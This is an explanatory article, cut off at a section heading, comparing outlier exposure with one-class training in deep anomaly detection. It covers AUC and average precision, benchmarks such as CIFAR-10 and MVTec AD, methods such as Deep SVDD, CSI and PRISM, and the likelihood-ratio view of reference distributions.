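# Outlier exposure versus one-class training in deep anomaly detection

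## What does an anomaly detector learn from, and how is it tested?

Anomaly detection is finding observations that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to stop fraudulent card payments, network operators to detect intrusions, and factories to remove damaged products from the line. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, trace its study in statistics back to the nineteenth century. What counts as an anomaly depends on the setting. A small change that matters in a patient's temperature would mean little in a share price, and a weekly shopping bill of $1,000 may be ordinary at Christmas but strange in July. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, therefore define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality".

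In practice, people supply that concept by collecting examples, called the normal data (the word does not refer to the Gaussian, or "normal", distribution). Training a detector on these examples alone is one-class training. A deep anomaly detector is a neural network that learns which features of the data matter, instead of relying on measurements that an engineer chose. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed also training such networks on large numbers of examples that are presumably not normal, such as random photographs from the web. They called this outlier exposure. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that an ordinary classifier trained with a few hundred random images beat the best specialised method of the time on an ImageNet benchmark. Whether that advantage extends to kinds of failure nobody has seen depends on which outliers the network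 trains on and which anomalies the test contains.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector assigns each input *x* an anomaly score *s(x)*, where a higher score means more anomalous. The user picks a threshold τ and flags *x* as an anomaly if *s(x)* ≥ τ. Lowering τ catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a fraud team that can investigate only *k* alerts a day wants as many real frauds as possible among the *k* highest scores. A company that blocks cards automatically must instead cap its false alarms, because each one angers a customer.

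Researchers who compare methods rarely know these costs, so they mostly report the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. Suppose three intact screws score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three damaged screws score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a damaged screw with an intact one. The damaged screws at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all three intact ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The damaged screw at 0.4 scores higher than two intact screws but lower than the one at 0.6, which gives two more. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A threshold of τ = 0.65 misses one damaged screw, while τ = 0.35 catches all three but raises one false alarm.

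AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal examples wrongly flagged as τ falls. For the six screws, the area under it is again 8/9. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. A detector that guesses gets 50%. Ruff and colleagues measured an AUC of 8.6% for one classical method on photographs of screws, which means that it ranked the damaged screw as more normal in more than nine pairs out of ten.

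AUC makes a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. If ten of 10,000 products are damaged, and a threshold catches all ten while flagging 1% of the intact ones, the AUC is at least 99%, yet roughly 100 of the 110 alarms are false. For this reason Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, leave out AUC and report average precision, which depends on the share of alarms that are real. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) does the same. Average precision is hard to compare across tests, however, because a detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the fraction of anomalies in the test set. Ruff and colleagues recommend reporting both measures when neither false alarms nor missed anomalies clearly matter more. Most papers on outlier exposure for images report AUC.

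### Where the training examples come from

For a long time, most researchers trained anomaly detectors only on normal data, partly because anomalies are scarce. *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) points out that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defects as possible, and that often nobody knows beforehand which defects will occur. Examples of rare diseases and machine failures are no easier to collect.

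A factory could overcome the scarcity of anomalies by damaging a few thousand products on purpose, but anomalies would still not form a class. It is much less clear how to draw a fair sample of everything that is not an intact screw than how to draw a fair sample of cats. Ruff and colleagues observe that if the labelled anomalies did represent all the others, the task would reduce to ordinary two-class classification. Usually they do not. A classifier trained on intact and dented screws can get every training example right by detecting dents, and then classify a rusty screw as normal. The traditional remedy is to learn a description of the normal data and treat whatever falls outside it as anomalous. The result of Liznerski and colleagues was surprising because a few hundred random pictures cannot come close to covering everything outside the normal data either.

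Training data assumed to be normal may contain anomalies. For example, a machine may already have been wearing out while engineers recorded its "healthy" behaviour. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) distinguish anomaly detection, where the training set may contain some anomalies, from novelty detection, where it is clean. They add that the literature uses the two names interchangeably. The main image benchmarks supply clean normal data, which makes them easier than many real applications.

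A developer who wants to go beyond normal data has three other supplies to draw on.

Auxiliary outliers are generic examples, not chosen to match the anomalies expected in use. For images they are usually random photographs from the web, and for text they can come from the English Wikipedia. They are easy to collect in very large numbers, but the collection may include some normal examples and may look nothing like the anomalies that eventually occur.

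Known anomalies are labelled examples of real failures, such as photographs of screws that customers returned. Ruff and colleagues consider them the most informative anomalies to train on and note that even a handful can markedly improve detection. Often only a handful are available. *DRL-Guided Neural Batch Sampling for Semi-Supervised Pixel-Level Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, uses five images for each type of defect.

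Synthetic anomalies are either random noise or altered normal data. CutPaste, for example, cuts a patch out of a normal image and pastes it back in a different place. Ruff and colleagues rank artificial examples last, below auxiliary outliers, which seems right for random noise but doubtful for well-designed alterations. Several of the strongest methods that Liznerski and colleagues list for industrial images train on synthetic defects, whereas random photographs hardly help on such images.

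One project can use several of these data sources. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset from a factory floor, contains both synthetic and real defects and provides separate splits for training with and without defects. The mix of training data determines which anomaly types are unseen, meaning that training included no examples of them. Under one-class training, every type is unseen. When training includes known anomalies, only some types are unseen, and a single average over all types can hide a large difference in performance between seen and unseen ones.

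### "Unsupervised", "semi-supervised" and "supervised"

Terms such as "semi-supervised" do not reliably tell the reader what a detector trained on. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of detectors, reserves "semi-supervised" for methods that use partial labels. Yet the *Supplementary Material for ADBench* lists under that heading both GANomaly, which is designed to learn from normal data alone, and Deep SAD, which pushes labelled anomalies away from the normal data. Both senses appear in earlier work, though Ruff and colleagues call the normal-only sense "confusing terminology".

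| Label | Who uses it this way | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Ruff and colleagues, *ADBench* | Unlabelled data, possibly with some anomalies in it |
| Semi-supervised | Older work that Ruff and colleagues criticise | Normal data only |
| Semi-supervised | Ruff and colleagues | Unlabelled data plus some labelled examples, normal or anomalous |
| Semi-supervised | *DRL-Guided Neural Batch Sampling for Semi-Supervised Pixel-Level Anomaly Detection* | Normal data plus a few known anomalies |
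| Unsupervised OE | Liznerski and colleagues | Normal data plus auxiliary outliers |
| Supervised OE | Liznerski and colleagues | Normal data plus auxiliary outliers |

In the last two rows, where "OE" stands for outlier exposure, both groups of methods receive exactly the same images. They differ in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is clearer to name the methods by what they do. A plain classifier, or BCE after its binary cross-entropy loss, learns to separate normal data from outliers as any two-class network would. A hypersphere classifier, or HSC, extends a one-class method. It pulls normal data towards a central point and pushes outliers away from it. "Outlier exposure" covers both, provided that the outliers are auxiliary. Training on known anomalies is different, even with the same loss, because those examples carry information about the failures that the user expects.

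Out-of-distribution detection is a related field in which the normal data is labelled with several classes and the aim is to detect inputs that belong to none of them. The labels help a great deal, so the field's results do not carry over directly to detectors whose normal data has no class labels.

### One-vs-rest and leave-one-class-out

Real anomalies are as hard to find for testing as for training, so researchers often build their tests from classification datasets. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and ships. In the one-vs-rest protocol, researchers treat one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. If airplanes are normal, the detector trains on 5,000 airplane pictures, and the test mixes 1,000 new ones with 9,000 pictures from the other classes. The researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and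 average the ten AUCs. ImageNet-30 works the same way with thirty classes of larger photographs. Liznerski and colleagues describe one-vs-rest as the litmus test in virtually all deep anomaly detection papers at leading venues, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses it, with ten random seeds for each class.

This test is unrealistic in that nine images in ten are anomalies, whereas anomalies are usually rare. The *Supplementary Material for ADBench* corrects for this by reducing them to 5%. Outlier exposure needs a further precaution because a random web collection might include the test classes, in which case some auxiliary outliers would in effect be known anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues therefore take outliers for CIFAR-10 from a collection of 80 million small web images after removing the CIFAR images from it. For ImageNet-30, they use the roughly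 22,000 categories of the full ImageNet without the 1,000 standard ones, though related categories may well remain.

In leave-one-class-out, nine CIFAR-10 classes together are normal and the tenth is the anomaly, so the detector has to accept cats, trucks and ships but still reject an airplane. Such normal data is harder to describe because it falls into several separate clusters. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) applies both this protocol and one-vs-rest to time series. Ahmed and Courville discourage one-vs-rest and recommend holding out one class while giving the detector the labels of the remaining classes. They argue that people who need a one-class detector are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, whereas one-vs-rest tests detectors on very different objects.

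### Defects on real products

MVTec AD, which Bergmann and colleagues at the software company MVTec released in 2019, comes closer to that practical case. It covers ten kinds of object, such as screws, pills and toothbrushes, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The 3,629 training images show only intact products. The test set has another 467 intact examples and 1,258 defective ones, which show 73 types of defect, including scratches, dents and missing parts. The researchers made the defects by hand to resemble those that occur in real production. Each of the fifteen categories is a separate problem with its own detector. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still treats MVTec AD as the standard industrial benchmark and averages its results over all fifteen.

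Some categories have very few test images. The toothbrush category has 30 defective and 12 intact brushes, which make 360 pairs, so a single defective brush that scores below all the intact ones lowers the category's AUC by 3.3 percentage points. This matters because the leading methods now score very close together. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) cites a method with an AUC of 99.8% at telling defective images from intact ones. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models also often differ by less than a percentage point at marking the defective region. Itintroduces a replacement dataset with eight harder scenarios, which feature transparent and overlapping objects and very small defects. State-of-the-art methods stayed below an average AU-PRO of 60% on the new dataset.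 AU-PRO measures how well a detector outlines each damaged region, so this figure is not comparable with an AUC for whole images. MVTec also withholds the answers for part of the test set and includes lighting that may be absent from the training images.

An airplane among images of birds is a semantic anomaly, meaning that the image shows the wrong kind of object. To detect it, a network needs features that capture what the object is, because a white cat can be closer in raw pixels to a white dog than to a black cat. In an image of a scratched screw, the object is right and nearly all of the image matches the normal data, so a network could recognise screws perfectly and still miss the scratch. For this reason, Bergmann and colleagues doubted that success on class-based tests would carry over to inspection.

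The distinction is not always clear. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, imagine a detector trained on photographs of birds, most of them against the sky. A bird on grass can then look more unusual to the detector than an airplane in the sky, because the background affects a score that is meant to reflect the object. Some tests fall in between, such as the one Ahmed and Courville built from six kinds of spider. Still, the distinction largely predicts when auxiliary outliers help. Photographs of cats and trucks help a detector distinguish airplanes from other objects, but they provide very little information about what a damaged screw looks like, and Liznerski and colleagues found that adding more of them barely changed the results on MVTec AD.

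## How does a network learn from normal examples alone?

When an ordinary classifier labels a cat as a dog, training adjusts its weights to make that error less likely. But if every training photograph shows an intact screw, a network that always outputs "intact" makes no errors. One-class training therefore needs something else to minimise. One approach trains the network to map normal examples close together, while another uses the normal data to create a task with known correct answers.

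### Deep SVDD

The best-known method of the first kind is Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. It extends support vector data description (SVDD), an older technique that finds the smallest sphere containing most of the normal data. Deep SVDD trains a network to produce features that fit inside a small sphere, whereas SVDD uses features that the user fixes in advance.

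The network φ turns an image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), which is a point in a space of many dimensions (128 in the CIFAR-10 experiments). The researchers choose a centre *c* in that space before training. Training then minimises the mean squared distance of the *n* normal examples from the centre:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖²

The last term in the loss is a small penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, *s(x)* = ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖². Computing the score requires only the network and *c*, so the detector does not need to store training images.

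The reasoning is that a network can bring 5,000 different airplane pictures to nearly the same point only if its features reflect what the pictures have in common. A picture of a ship lacks some of those properties, so it should land further away. Training only brings the airplane pictures together, and it does not ensure that ships land further away because it never includes one.

The paper also describes a version for training data that may contain some anomalies. It shrinks the sphere's radius directly and lets a few examples stay outside. The parameter ν caps their share, so setting ν to 0.01 allows at most 1% of the training examples to lie outside. On the clean training sets of the paper's two main benchmarks, this version did slightly worse on average than the simple loss.

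### How the sphere collapses

The simple loss has a useless minimum. Take a network with one input and one output, φ(*x*) = *wx* + *b*, and let *c* = 1. If *w* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is 1 for every input. Every distance to *c* is then zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest it can be. But a damaged screw also gets a score of zero, so the detector is no better than guessing. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They proved that three design choices make it possible, and they excluded all three.

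- **A trainable centre.** A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. If training can also move *c* to that output, the loss falls to zero. The researchers therefore fix *c* in advance, somewhere other than the all-zero output. Before this training begins, they run the network once on some normal data and use the mean of its outputs.
- **Bias terms.** These are constants that a layer adds to its output, like *b* in the example. With the weights of one layer at zero, its biases alone can steer every input to *c*. Deep SVDD uses no bias terms.
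- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid unit, for instance, never outputs more than 1. If one of its inputs is always positive, a large enough weight pushes the unit close to 1 for every image, and the next layer can use that constant as a bias. Deep SVDD therefore uses functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has no upper limit. (*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives this rule the wrong way round and recommends bounded functions.)

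These restrictions block the known routes to collapse, but the proofs do not show that a network that obeys them will separate normal images from anomalous ones. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues still describe how to prevent collapse as a "recurring question".

Later methods change the loss instead of restricting the network. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) allows bias terms and bounded functions again, and replaces the restrictions with either a method based on injected noise or a penalty when the network's outputs vary too little within a small batch of images. In *ADPretrain* (2025) and *ResAD++* (2025), the loss stops pulling an example inwards once it is inside the sphere. Even so, *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists collapse first among the weaknesses of Deep SVDD, and also criticises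 the method for estimating the centre and radius roughly instead of training them.

Training with outliers can also stop the network from mapping every input to the centre. The hypersphere classifier of Liznerski and colleagues adds a loss term that grows without limit as an outlier approaches the centre, which makes that mapping the worst solution. Without outliers, and with the centre at zero, its loss is the same as Deep SVDD's. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives each known class its own sphere and penalises examples of other classes that fall inside it. Both methods need examples from outside the normal class, so neither is one-class training.

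### Why compactness is not enough

Even a network that avoids collapse may learn the wrong features. Suppose one feature measures the depth of a screw's thread and another measures the brightness of the background. Both barely change across photographs of intact screws, so both give a low loss. Only the first changes when the thread is damaged, but nothing in the training data favours it. Training also suppresses features that vary widely among intact screws, even those that would take far more extreme values on damaged ones.

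Ruff and colleagues got mixed results, in a pattern that fits this account. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the AUC of Deep SVDD ranged from 88.5% to 99.7% depending on which digit was normal. On CIFAR-10 it averaged only about 65%, and with birds as the normal class it was 50.8%, close to chance. For frogs, deer and trucks, older methods that learn no features did better. Kernel density estimation, which scores an image by how densely the training data surround it, reached 74.9% on frogs against 67.7% for Deep SVDD. The researchers noticed that typical images in these classes share a simple overall appearance. Most truck pictures, for example, divide horizontally into street and sky. They suggest that a network built around small local features may be a poor choice for such classes, and the compactness loss did not make up for this.

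It is also unclear how much of the success on digits came from compactness. Deep SVDD started from the weights of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so some of the useful features may come from that earlier training.

*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* also points out that pulling normal data towards *c* does not make the data fill the sphere evenly, and large parts of it can remain empty. An anomaly that lands in an empty part still gets a low score.

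### Predicting how an image was transformed

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) replaced compactness with a classification task built from the normal images. This is self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data and not from a person. They flipped each image or left it alone (two options), shifted it left or right by a quarter of its width or not at all (three options), shifted it up or down by a quarter of its height or not at all (three options), and rotated it by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° (four options). Combining these options gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 transformations. For CIFAR-10, 5,000 airplane pictures become 360,000, each labelled with the transformation that produced it. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label.

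Collapse is no longer a good solution, because a network that gives the same output for every picture is right only one time in 72. The task also favours particular features. A zebra's stripes may be enough to identify it, for example, but telling whether the picture is upside down requires information about the animal's shape (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019, *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*).

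To score a new image, the detector applies every transformation to it and records the probability that the classifier assigns to the transformation that was applied. With only the four rotations, a new airplane might get probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.94, which average 0.95. A frog might get 0.60, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25, which average 0.35, because the classifier never learned to recognize a frog's orientation. A low average means a high anomaly score. Golan and El-Yaniv mainly use a refined score that models the full set of probabilities normal images produce under each transformation and measures how well the new image's probabilities fit. They report that the plain average performs only slightly worse.

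Their detector averaged an AUC of 86.0% on CIFAR-10, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD. With cars as the normal class, the scores were 95.7% and 65.9%. But the comparison overstates what the new task alone contributed, because the Deep SVDD figures came from the original paper, which used a much smaller network. Another test suggests that the classifier learned what the normal class looks like. The researchers trained it on images of the digit 3, then gradually altered an image of a 0 to make it score as more normal, and the 0 came to resemble a 3.

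The method depends on the transformation making a visible difference to the normal data. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this with pairs of digits and only two transformations at a time:

| Normal digit | Anomaly | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Was the image flipped left to right? | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Was the image flipped left to right? | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | Was the image shifted by 7 pixels? | 91.9% |

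An 8 looks almost the same when flipped, so the classifier learns little from trying to tell flipped 8s from unflipped ones. A 3 looks different when flipped, and a classifier that has learned to recognise flipped 3s is uncertain about an 8. Shifting the 8 gives the network a change it can detect. The method also performed poorly when the normal data was varied. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, the AUC was only 59.1% with household electrical devices as the normal group.

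Hendrycks and colleagues improved the method by training the network to predict rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift separately. The anomaly score is the negative of the sum of the probabilities for the three correct answers across all 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. This raised the CIFAR-10 average to 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for rotation alone. On ImageNet-30, rotation alone reached 65.3%. Adding shifts, a prediction of whether the image had been resized, and a network component that compares distant parts of the image raised this to 85.7%.

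A classifier's uncertainty about which transformation was applied reveals an anomaly only if the anomaly disturbs the cues that the classifier uses. A frog usually disturbs them when the normal images are airplanes, but a screw with a small scratch may be as easy to orient as an intact one, in which case its anomaly score will be just as low.

### Contrasting an image with its rotated copies

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, combined rotation with contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images with one another. They started from an existing method called SimCLR. It makes two random variants of each image by cropping it, changing its colours or mirroring it. The network learns to give the two variants similar features and to push them away from the features of every other image in the batch. For one variant with features *z*, whose partner has features *z*⁺, the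 loss is

−log [ exp(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*z*, *z*′)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the partner and all the variants of other images. If the network gave every image the same features, all the similarities would be equal, and the loss for a batch of *B* images would be log(2*B* − 1), far from its minimum. Pushing images apart therefore prevents the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD.

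CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", adds copies of every image rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. It treats each rotated copy as a different image, so the network learns to represent an upright airplane differently from the same airplane on its side. A second part of the loss trains the network to predict the rotation, as in the earlier methods.

The score has two corresponding parts, both computed for each of the new image's four rotations. The first is the image's similarity to its closest match in the training set, multiplied by the length of the image's feature vector. Length is included because contrastive training tends to make the vectors of normal images longer. The second part measures how strongly the network favours the correct rotation. A high total means that the image is normal. Unlike Deep SVDD, CSI needs the features of its training images, or a well-chosen subset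 of them, to score a new image.

CSI averaged 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNet-30. The researchers also compared training the network to pull altered copies towards the original with training it to push them away. SimCLR without these alterations scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10.

| Alteration | Pulled towards the original | Pushed away from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
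| Shuffled image parts | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Added noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |

The same rotated pictures can therefore lower the AUC by 11 percentage points or raise it by 6, depending on how training uses them. Part of the gain comes from the rotation-prediction task rather than the contrast. Without that task, Tack and colleagues got 91.6%.

Tack and colleagues explain CSI's improvement by treating each rotated copy as out-of-distribution relative to the original, and Salehi and colleagues' survey describes the method the same way. CSI counts as one-class training because its training set contains only normal photographs. Yet a sideways airplane that the network learns to separate from upright ones serves much the same purpose as a synthetic anomaly. The two kinds of training are therefore not sharply distinct, and choosing the alteration requires guessing what anomalies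 look like. Tack and colleagues recommend copies that are clearly different from the normal data but still close to it. Rotation suits photographs of airplanes and horses, which usually have an obvious right way up. On textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made the detector worse than plain SimCLR, whereas added noise improved it.

Real outside images did not work as a simple substitute, and performance fell when the researchers added them to the contrast. They attribute this to the loss, which also trains the network to distinguish the outside images from one another. Learning to do so does not help it recognise normal data.

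### Filtering the training data

One-class detectors remain widespread, but they depend on clean training data. McIntosh and Branzan Albu (2026) point out in *BAAF* that a detector that fits its training images closely will learn any defects among them as normal and then miss similar defects in use. Their remedy works with any one-class detector. They divide the training images into separate groups, train one detector on each group, and use each detector to score the images it was not trained on. They remove any image that most of these detectors flag, then train the final detector on the rest.

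This works because two randomly chosen anomalies are rarely alike. A detector that has learned one strange scratch as normal will still flag a different one in another group. When anomalies made up 10% of the training images, filtering raised the AUC of eight detectors on MVTec AD by an average of 17 percentage points. Filtering requires several extra rounds of training, and it would not work for a fault that affects most of the products, since the same defect would then appear in every group.

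### Detection without any training

Networks that nobody has trained raise doubts about how much one-class training contributes in the first place. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, built a detector called PRISM from networks with random weights that they never trained. Normal examples pass through the network once, and the detector records the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the resulting features *g(x)*. The covariance describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

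*s(x)* = √[ (*g(x)* − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*g(x)* − μ) ]

The small term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. This distance measures a deviation relative to the spread of the normal data. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among normal examples and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A deviation of 1 is unremarkable in the first feature but is ten standard deviations in the second. The distance in Deep SVDD treats both deviations alike and relies on training to shrink the features that vary. PRISM corrects for spread using a formula, and its fixed weights cannot collapse.

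On 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, PRISM had a mean AUC of 86.4%, against 74.8% for Deep SVDD. That was the highest average among the 15 detectors compared, although its lead over several trained detectors was not statistically significant. Even without the random network, Mahalanobis distance on the raw data scored 82.4%. Deep SVDD's learned features therefore brought no advantage in this comparison, though it might have done better with careful tuning for each dataset. Its results also varied more between runs than those of any other method.

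Random features help because they are nonlinear, so they can turn a difference in spread into a difference in average. For example, a measurement might average zero for both normal and anomalous examples but vary twice as much among the anomalies. If it follows a bell curve in each group and the network sets negative values to zero, each group's average becomes about 0.4 times its standard deviation, which makes the anomalies' average twice that of the normal examples. PRISM uses a slightly different function that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, with almost the same effect.

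For images, PRISM computes a separate mean and covariance at each position. It reached an AUC of 92.9% on MVTec AD, while the best detectors with pretrained features reached 99.2%. The choice of distance mattered more than it did for tables. Across MVTec AD and VisA, a second collection of product photographs, the same random features scored 90.4% with Mahalanobis distance but only 71.2% with ordinary distance from the mean. Network design also mattered, as standard image networks with random weights reached at most 79.5% with their usual scoring methods.

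Yi and colleagues tested only for product defects, so their results do not show whether random features could tell an airplane from a ship. Comparing each position in an image with the same position in normal photographs also suits products that always appear in the same place. PRISM did noticeably worse on screws and on pictures of several loose capsules or pieces of macaroni.

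## What does each way of training assume about where anomalies lie?

A detector trained only on intact screws has never processed a damaged one, but it still has to rank some unfamiliar screws as more suspicious than others. Any such ranking depends on an assumption about where anomalies lie. The easiest way to identify this assumption is to start with the detector an engineer could build with complete knowledge, then see which part of that knowledge each kind of training replaces with an assumption.

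### The best test with complete knowledge

Let h₁(x) be the density of the normal data at x, which is high where normal examples are common and low where they are rare. Let h₂(x) be the density of the anomalies. The best possible test accepts x as normal when

h₁(x) / h₂(x) > ρ

and flags it otherwise. Statisticians call this a likelihood-ratio test.

Accepting a small region of possible inputs avoids false alarms in proportion to h₁ in that region and lets anomalies through in proportion to h₂. To minimize false alarms at a fixed rate of missed anomalies, a detector should therefore accept the regions with the highest ratio of h₁ to h₂ first and stop when the misses reach the limit. Swapping any of these regions for ones with a lower ratio would cause more false alarms at the same rate of missed anomalies.

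If a missed anomaly and a false alarm are equally bad, the right ρ is the number of anomalies per normal example, so rarer anomalies justify accepting more inputs as normal. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* notes that users of anomaly detectors instead choose ρ from the error rates they want. The choice of ρ does not affect the AUC. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that two scores have the same AUC on every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. A detector can therefore replace the ratio with any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

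Nobody knows h₂, so every method substitutes something for it, openly or implicitly. This substitute is the reference distribution, the distribution of anomalies that the method contrasts with the normal data.

### Two guesses in one dimension

Suppose a machine produces a single reading x. Normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the threshold ρ is 1.

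One guess is that anomalies are equally likely anywhere between −10 and 10. Then h₂ is 1/20, or 0.05, throughout that range. The density of the bell curve exceeds 0.05 between about −2.04 and 2.04, so the test accepts readings there.

Another guess is that anomalies cluster around 5 and follow N(5,1). The ratio simplifies to exp(12.5 − 5x), which is greater than 1 whenever x is below 2.5. The test accepts a reading of 2, but it also accepts −6, even though normal data produce a reading that low only about once in a billion. The density of N(5,1) at −6 is smaller still, by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁸, so under this guess −6 is overwhelming evidence that the machine is fine.

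| Reference distribution | Readings accepted | Normal readings flagged | N(5,1) anomalies missed | Evenly spread anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | Between −2.04 and 2.04 | 4.2% | 0.15% | 20% |
| N(5,1) | Below 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 62.5% |

The same risk appears in the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Under the uniform guess, readings are ranked by their distance from zero, and under the N(5,1) guess, by x itself. If the anomalies do follow N(5,1), ranking by distance has an AUC of 99.96% and ranking by x has 99.98%, so the correct guess gains almost nothing. If the anomalies are spread evenly from −10 to 10, ranking by distance has an AUC of 92%, while ranking by x has 50%, which is chance.

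A correct guess about where anomalies lie helps more when the anomalies are subtle. If they followed N(1,1), which overlaps heavily with the normal readings, ranking by x would reach 76%, compared with 64% for ranking by distance.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* gives a medical version of the N(5,1) case. A classifier is trained on healthy patients and on sick patients who all have high blood pressure, then tested on a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. Such a reading is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the sick patients in the training data, so the ratio of healthy to sick density is high and the classifier labels the patient healthy. To address this, the paper mixes uniform noise into the training anomalies.

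### Why one-class training amounts to a constant density

When h₂ is the same everywhere, dividing h₁ by it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so the test accepts x wherever the normal density h₁ exceeds a fixed level. Statisticians call the accepted region a density level set, and much of the theory of one-class detection is about estimating such sets.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that estimating a level set is a classification problem in disguise. They started from a common assumption, that anomalies are "not concentrated", and made it precise by choosing a reference distribution. Their recipe is to label the real data as normal, draw artificial examples from the reference distribution, label those as anomalous, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. If the artificial examples carry ρ times the total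 weight of the real ones, the probability that an example found at x is normal is

h₁(x) / (h₁(x) + ρ h₂(x))

This probability exceeds one half exactly when h₁(x)/h₂(x) exceeds ρ, so the best classifier is also the best test. With the uniform guess and ρ = 1, the probability is 89% at a reading of 0 and 8% at a reading of 3. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value exactly when its accepted region approaches the true level set. Any good classification method can therefore serve as an anomaly detector, as long as the artificial examples come from the chosen reference distribution. They warned that generating the examples in other ways can give poor results.

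Most one-class methods use no artificial examples, but several still flag low-density inputs, as an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a detector that estimates h₁ and flags low values ranks inputs in the same order as such a classifier. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), a close relative of SVDD, neither estimates a density nor uses noise, but Ruff and colleagues point out in their review that, with a standard Gaussian kernel, the region it accepts converges to a density level set as the training data grow.

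The review also derives SVDD's small sphere from the uniform assumption. Suppose a sphere of radius R encloses the normal data, and an anomaly inside it incurs a loss of R² minus its squared distance from the centre. If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, their average loss is at most R² times the share of the space that the sphere occupies, which is at most R². A smaller sphere lowers this bound, so enclosing the normal data as tightly as possible limits the loss from missed anomalies.

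The correspondence is looser for Deep SVDD because its sphere lies in the space of learned features, where equal volumes need not match equal volumes of possible images.

Uniformity also depends on the scale used to measure the data. For card payments between $1 and $10,000, a uniform distribution over dollars puts 99% of the anomalies above $100, whereas a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the amount puts half of them there. The two distributions lead to different level sets. Steinwart and colleagues accordingly treat the reference distribution as part of the definition of an anomaly, which the user should choose to fit the application.

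They tested their approach on 11,664 hours of network traffic from one computer, each hour described by 12 measurements. An SVM trained against uniform noise had a much lower error than the one-class SVM at nearly every threshold. They acknowledge that the comparison may have been unfair, because they also measured the error against uniform noise, which the one-class SVM does not use.

A detector can find the level set almost perfectly and still do badly on a test with real labels, such as intrusions against legitimate traffic, if the real anomalies do not lie where the reference distribution puts them. The same applies to one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10, where a high AUC can mean that the method learns well or that its reference distribution happens to suit the other nine classes.

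### Why uniform noise fails in many dimensions

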